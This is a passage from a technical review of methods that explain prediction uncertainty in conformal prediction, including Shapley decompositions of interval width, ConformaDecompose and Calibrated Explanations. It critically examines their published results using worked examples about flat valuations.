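They also tested whether each source helps in particular groups, such as women or people with mild cognitive impairment. For women, the p-values were 0.014 for tau and 0.0002 for MRI, while for men both were 1.00. To get the p-values for women, they set every calibration patient's sex to "female", computed the fitted median Shapley value for each patient, and ran a t-test on these values, treating them as independent measurements.

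But all these values come from one fitted function, so they share its errors. If the function depended only on sex, all 175 values would be identical and the p-value would be 0 or 1, however noisy the data were. Of the 36 published p-values, 14 are 1.00 and two are 0. Refitting the function on resampled patients would show how much of the apparent difference between women and men comes from chance.

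## Which inputs make a prediction interval wide?

Suppose a bank's valuation model gives one flat an interval of 4 to 4.6 million kroner and another 3 to 8 million. The owner of the second flat will want to know what makes its price so hard to predict. Here the Shapley formula divides the width of a prediction interval among the features, whereas the conformal Shapley intervals in the previous section put a range around a feature's contribution to accuracy.

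### Uncertain predictions and uncertain explanations

Explaining an uncertain prediction means finding out why the outcome is hard to predict. This differs from measuring the uncertainty of an explanation, which is how far a computed attribution could be from whichever of the three targets the user has chosen. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate lines of research, but papers on "uncertainty-aware explanations" often mix them.

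Either kind of uncertainty can be large while the other is small. A bank with data on millions of sales could know almost exactly how much its model's valuations depend on size, but bidding would still make each price unpredictable. Conversely, suppose two training runs produce models that both have an average prediction of 0. If one model gives two features attributions of 6 and 1, and the other gives them 5 and 2, both models predict 7 but their explanations differ.

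### Dividing up the width

Suppose a bank trains and calibrates its model with every combination of two features, and gets these interval widths for one flat, in units of 100,000 kroner:

| Features in the model | Interval width |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 8 |
| A and B | 5 |

With no features, the model predicts the average price for every flat, and the interval is 10 wide. Adding feature A first narrows the interval by 4, and adding it after B narrows it by 3, so A accounts for the average of the two, 3.5. Adding B first narrows it by 2, and adding it after A narrows it by 1, so B accounts for 1.5. Together they account for the whole reduction from 10 to 5.

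Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, apply this calculation to conformal intervals. For every set of features, they train a new model, compute its errors on the calibration cases and build a new interval. They can also divide the upper or lower end of the interval among the features in the same way. An engineer planning flood defences, for example, may care only about the upper end of the interval for a river's level.

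If every flat gets the same margin, the attributions are also the same for every flat and describe how much each feature narrows the intervals in general. Explaining why one flat has a wider interval than another requires a method whose interval widths depend on the input, such as normalized scores or conformalized quantile regression.

With such a method, including a feature's value can widen an interval. Suppose every flat gets an interval 2 million kroner wide when the model has no information about which flats are penthouses. With that information, the width is 4.8 million for penthouses and 0.8 million for other flats. The feature adds 2.8 million to the width for a penthouse, but that is no reason to remove it, because the narrower intervals would miss more of the penthouse prices.

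Il Idrissi and colleagues also try proportional Shapley values, which divide any overlap between features unequally. In the example, A narrows the interval by 4 on its own and B by 2, but together they narrow it by only 5, so they overlap by 1. Ordinary Shapley values take half of this overlap from each feature. The proportional version takes more from the feature with the larger value on its own. With the raw widths of 6 for A and 8 for B, it takes more from B, leaving 3.57 for A and 1.43 for B. If the bank first subtracts the starting width of 10, it takes more from A, leaving 3.33 for A and 1.67 for B. The researchers present this subtraction as optional, but it changes the results.

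### Thousands of refits

An exact calculation for $d$ features requires $2^d$ models. To reduce this number, Il Idrissi and colleagues sample $m$ of the orders in which features can be added, which requires at most $m \times d$ models. They prove that the estimates are right on average and converge to the exact values as $m$ grows.

The test of the approximation used linear regressions on 1,000 simulated cases with 16 features. The exact method needs 65,536 models. Sampling 1,000 orders of the features was about ten times as fast, partly because different orders often share the same sets of features.

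With more features, different orders rarely share models. For data on crime in US communities, with 101 features, 200 orders required 19,780 models, close to the maximum of 20,200. Fitting them at one second each would take five and a half hours. For data on blog comments, with 238 features, the experiment used only 50 orders, so each attribution is an average of 50 differences. The method requires refitting the model, so a hospital that is unable to do this could not use it.

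### Noise and missing information

Il Idrissi and colleagues also ran a simulation like the one Watson and colleagues used for their entropy-based attributions. Five features affected the noise, five affected the average outcome and one had no effect. Attributions based on interval width fell between those for the average outcome and those for the variance, so features that affected the average also received credit for the width.

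The researchers take this as evidence that intervals, which depend on quantiles, capture more than the mean and variance do. But the simulated outcome is normally distributed once all the features are known, so its mean and variance determine every quantile. A likelier reason is the refitting. If the model knows only the features in $S$, the variance of the outcome is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X_S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(X)\mid X_S\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(f^*(X)\mid X_S\big)}_{\text{missing information}},$$

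where $\sigma^2(X)$ is the noise variance and $f^*(X)$ the average outcome. A model that doesn't know a flat's size makes larger errors, so its intervals have to be wider even if size has nothing to do with the noise. Watson and colleagues' measure includes only the noise, averaged over the unknown features.

The two quantities are useful for different decisions. A bank deciding which data to collect should include the missing information, while one that already has all the data and wants to know why some flats are hard to value should look at the noise.

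On real data, Il Idrissi and colleagues mainly compared rankings. For concrete strength, ranking the features by their effect on the interval's width gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the prediction. For the number of comments on Facebook posts, the ranking for the upper end of the interval depended on the type of model and the version of the Shapley value. Nobody knows the right ranking for these data, so the differences do not show which ranking to trust.

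### Attributions without refitting

Permutation importance takes less computation because it can shuffle a feature's values instead of removing the feature. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nijat Mehdiyev and colleagues that combines it with conformal intervals in process monitoring, which predicts the outcomes of ongoing business processes. Mehdiyev and colleagues shuffle the values in the training, calibration and test sets.

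The effect of shuffling a feature depends on which set it is shuffled in. With a fixed margin, shuffling it in the test set moves the intervals but cannot change their width. If the model relies on the feature, shuffling it in the calibration set makes the model's errors larger and so widens every interval. Shuffling it in the training set requires refitting the model.

For models that predict labels, *Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (Johansson, Sönströd and Maalej, 2025) applies SHAP to conformal p-values. Each possible label has its own p-value, which is low when the label fits poorly, and the prediction set contains the labels with p-values above $\alpha$. The attributions therefore show which features keep a label in the set or push it out.

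P-values allow explanations that probabilities do not, because p-values have no fixed total. The probabilities of two labels add up to 1, so a feature that raises one must lower the other by the same amount. But an unusual measurement could lower both p-values, for example from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.04 and 0.03, which would change a 90% prediction set from both labels to neither. SHAP would attribute both drops to that measurement, which would help a user recognize an unusual case. Johansson and colleagues demonstrated the method on several benchmark data sets.

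### The calibration set's share of the width

The width of a conformal interval depends on both the flat being valued and the calibration cases. If the calibration errors double, every interval becomes twice as wide, even though the flat has not changed. An attribution that divides the full width among the inputs therefore mixes how hard this flat is to value with how hard the whole data set is to predict.

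*A Tale of Two Uncertainties*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes splitting the interval's width into a global part, which is a baseline that comes from calibration, and a local part, which is the case's deviation from that baseline. Shapley values divide both parts among the features, and all the attributions add up to the full width.

A simple version of the idea uses the average width as the baseline. Suppose 10% of flats are penthouses with intervals 4.8 million kroner wide, and the rest have intervals 0.8 million wide. The average is 1.2 million, so a penthouse's interval has a global part of 1.2 million and a local part of 3.6 million. For any other flat, the local part is −0.4 million. This split does not fully separate the flat's effect on the width from the calibration set's effect. If the calibrated multiplier $\hat q$ rises by half, the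 penthouse's local part also rises by half, to 5.4 million.

The paper reports that the decomposition removed ambiguity about the source of uncertainty and could substantially affect decisions. The tests used synthetic and semi-synthetic data, which suits this question because researchers can know where the uncertainty comes from. These tests are weaker evidence of how well the method works on real data.

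### Narrowing the calibration set around one case

ConformaDecompose looks for the calibration cases that make an interval wide, rather than the features. It starts with the normal interval and then reduces the influence of calibration cases unlike the new one:

1. Describe each calibration case by its features, the model's prediction and an estimate of how unstable that prediction is.
2. Group the cases into $K$ clusters and rank the clusters by their distance from the new case.
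3. Starting with the most distant cluster, reduce the weight of its cases from 1 to a tiny value, such as 0.001, and recompute the interval.
4. Keep the change if the interval does not get wider, then try the next cluster.

The difference between the starting width and the narrowest width counts as "reducible" uncertainty, meaning the part that comes from calibrating on unlike cases.

Yapicioglu and colleagues illustrate this with used-car advertisements, about 220,000 for training and 73,000 for calibration. For a seven-year-old car priced at about \$40,300, the interval narrowed from \$4,855 to \$4,545, or 6.4%, with four clusters. They conclude that very old cars with high mileage had widened the interval. Removing that cluster reduced the width by \$605, almost twice the total reduction of \$310, although the procedure is supposed to keep the narrowest interval it finds.

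The reducible share depends heavily on the number of clusters. For the used cars, it was 2.7% with two clusters, 6.4% with four, 23.2% with six and 18.8% with eight. Yapicioglu and colleagues suggest choosing the number that gives the largest reduction. But the method can narrow an interval and never widens it, so it will tend to find some reduction by chance even if all the calibration cases are equally hard to predict. With normally distributed errors, a 90% margin based on 300 cases varies by about 5% from sample to sample. Chance matters little with 73,000 calibration cases, but one of the test data sets, on the noise from aircraft wing sections, has only 1,503 cases in total.

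The paper compares the starting and narrowed intervals on four data sets, with a 90% target and five clusters:

| Data | Starting width | Narrowed width | Starting coverage | Narrowed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from wing sections | 7.8 | 7.0 | 89% | 87% |
| Age of abalone | 6.7 | 5.7 | 91% | 85% |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 5.6 | 4.9 | 89% | 87% |
| Power plant output | 10.0 | 9.3 | 89% | 87% |

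These widths imply reductions of 7% to 15%, not the "up to 1.0%" stated in the text. Part of the reduction comes from lower coverage. If the scaled errors are roughly normal, lowering coverage from 91% to 85% narrows an ordinary interval by 15%, which accounts for the entire reduction for abalone. Lowering it from 89% to 87% narrows the interval by 5%, which accounts for between two fifths and three quarters of the reduction in the other three data sets.

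Yapicioglu and colleagues say that their method is diagnostic and provides "no conformal guarantees". A user should therefore still report the starting interval. In their ridge regression version, the starting interval also loses its strict guarantee, because instability is estimated from the errors on the calibration cases themselves. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, shows that calibration can give more weight to nearby cases and still guarantee marginal coverage, so that method suits someone who wants to use the localized interval itself.

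Yapicioglu and colleagues also report that reducible width was strongly correlated with the instability of the model's prediction, usually above 0.9. They treat this as evidence that the method measures what it should. However, the correlation is largely built in. If $\sigma^*$ is the instability estimate for the new case, the reducible width is

$$W_{\text{red}} = 2\sigma^*\,(\hat q_{\text{start}} - \hat q_{\text{narrowed}}),$$

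so it would be perfectly correlated with $\sigma^*$ if the difference in brackets were the same for every case. Dividing by the starting width removes $\sigma^*$. The correlations for this reducible share ranged from −0.60 to 0.90, which gives little support to the claim.

### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, a method and Python package, shows how inputs affect a prediction's uncertainty and puts an interval around each feature's weight. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Calibrated Explanations* and tested it on 25 benchmark data sets. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* extended it to models that predict numbers.

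For those models, the method adds each signed calibration error to the new prediction. This gives a distribution of possible outcomes for the flat. Its median is the calibrated prediction $\varphi$, and its 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% prediction interval. Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, describe how the weights follow from this. The method changes feature $f$ while keeping the others fixed, then averages the calibrated predictions for the altered inputs to get $\varphi_f$, with lower and upper limits $\varphi_f^{\text{low}}$ and $\varphi_f^{\text{high}}$. The feature's weight and its interval are

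$$\varphi-\varphi_f \quad\text{and}\quad \big[\varphi-\varphi_f^{\text{high}},\; \varphi-\varphi_f^{\text{low}}\big].$$

Suppose the calibrated valuation of a flat is 4.3 million kroner, with an interval from 3.7 to 4.9 million. Changing the flat's size gives an average valuation of 3.8 million, with limits of 3.2 and 4.4 million. The weight of size is then the difference, 0.5 million, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.1 million.

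This interval extends 0.6 million either side of the weight, as far as the price interval extends from the valuation. Every feature's interval is equally wide because they all use the same calibration errors. A feature that the model ignores would have a weight of 0 but still get an interval from −0.6 to 0.6 million. Only a version that scales the errors by the difficulty of the input could give features intervals of different widths.

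The coverage guarantee applies to the outcome, here the sale price of the flat. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) describes the prediction's interval as covering "the true target" with the chosen confidence. According to the package's documentation, *Conformal Interval Regression (CPS)*, calibration and new data must be exchangeable or have matching distributions, and coverage is not guaranteed under drift.

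None of this guarantees that the interval for a weight contains any of the three targets for explanations. The fitted model's weight needs no interval, because the method can compute it directly. The interval leaves out variation over retraining, because the method uses only one fitted model. Its coverage of the effect of size in the real market is unknown, because no calibration case provides that effect. If the altered flat were exchangeable with the calibration flats, the interval would contain the difference between the original flat's valuation and the altered flat's sale price, but the altered flat may not exist.

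For two labels, the method uses Venn-Abers calibration, which turns a model's score into a pair of probabilities. It adds the new case to the calibration set, first with the negative label and then with the positive one, and each time fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies. The two curves give a lower and an upper probability. One of these is perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of cases given a probability of 70% turn out positive, but nobody can tell which one until the label is known.

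The width of this interval shows how much one more calibration case would change the curve, but the interval does not bound an individual patient's risk. Suppose a model gives every patient the same score, and 300 of 1,000 calibration patients have the disease. The two probabilities are 300/1,001 and 301/1,001, so the interval is only 0.1 percentage points wide. The probabilities are calibrated, but they do not distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk.

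### Changing the inputs to reduce uncertainty

*Ensured* also introduces explanations that show which changes to a case's features would narrow the interval. When several changes would do this, it ranks them by a balance between low uncertainty and high probability. CONFEX similarly searches for a change that leads to a confident prediction. If a bank refuses a loan, for example, such a method could look for a change to the application that would lead to a confident prediction of approval.

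Such a change describes how the model behaves, and making it in reality may not have the same effect. The marginal guarantee also doesn't apply to the search's result, because it is selected from many possible inputs rather than being a random new case. CONFEX reduces this problem by calibrating on nearby cases, but doesn't remove it, because the search doesn't pick its result at random from the neighbourhood.

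### How to check an uncertainty attribution

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, propose testing uncertainty attributions on five properties, with eight metrics:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Replace the features with the highest attributions and see whether the uncertainty falls |
| Consistency | Repeat the calculation with different random numbers |
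| Continuity | Compare the attributions of similar inputs |
| Compactness | Measure whether a few features account for most of the uncertainty |
| Conveyance | Make one feature extreme and see whether its attribution rises, or compare the attributions with a mathematical approximation |

They tested attributions for small neural networks that predict wine quality or recognize handwritten digits. To get an error range, they ran each network repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random neurons, or dropconnect, which switches off random connections. They computed attributions for every run and used the variance of each feature's attribution as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty.

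This approach treats the uncertainty of an explanation as an explanation of the prediction's uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues note that the two match only under certain conditions; for example, the attributions must add up to the prediction. Even then, the separate variances of the attributions may not add up to the prediction's variance. In the earlier example, the attributions changed from 6 and 1 to 5 and 2 while the prediction stayed at 7. The changes cancel, so each attribution has a positive variance but the prediction has none. Only the entries of the full covariance matrix, which also records how the attributions vary together, add up to the prediction's variance.

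These are some of the results for the wine data with dropout:

| Attribution method | Agreement in rankings between repeats (1 is perfect) | Rise in rank of an extreme feature | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.96 | 0.72 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 0.72 | 26 |
| Input times gradient | 0.97 | 0.72 | 26 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.01 | −0.50 | 4.5 |
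| LIME | 0.13 | −2.01 | 510 |

The top three methods use the network's internal calculations. Sampled Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, rely on randomly altered inputs. This adds variation unrelated to the network's uncertainty, so their rankings barely agree between repeated runs. Yet sampled Shapley values had the best score for sensitivity to small changes, so a good score on one metric can be misleading.

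The metrics also have problems. For the digits, the altered parts of the image fell in rank with every method. This could be due to the attributions or to how the test altered the images. Replacing features can also create unusual inputs that make the network more uncertain, so a good attribution can score poorly on the correctness test. The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues recommend using several metrics. They describe their experiments, which used 100 test cases per fold in five-fold cross-validation, as illustrations.

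They did not test attributions of conformal widths, and some of their tests would need changes to do so. With a fixed margin, making a feature extreme doesn't change the width, so even a perfect attribution would fail the conveyance test. With normalized scores, the result depends on whether the model that estimates the error size reacts to extreme values. Decision trees, for instance, give the same estimate for every value beyond the range of their training data.

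Simulations offer a more direct check, because the researcher decides which features affect the noise. On real data, the user should first check coverage in the groups that matter. In the earlier fixed-margin example, penthouses and ordinary flats had intervals of the same width, but the penthouse intervals missed every price. An attribution could divide that width perfectly among the features without showing that penthouses are harder to value.
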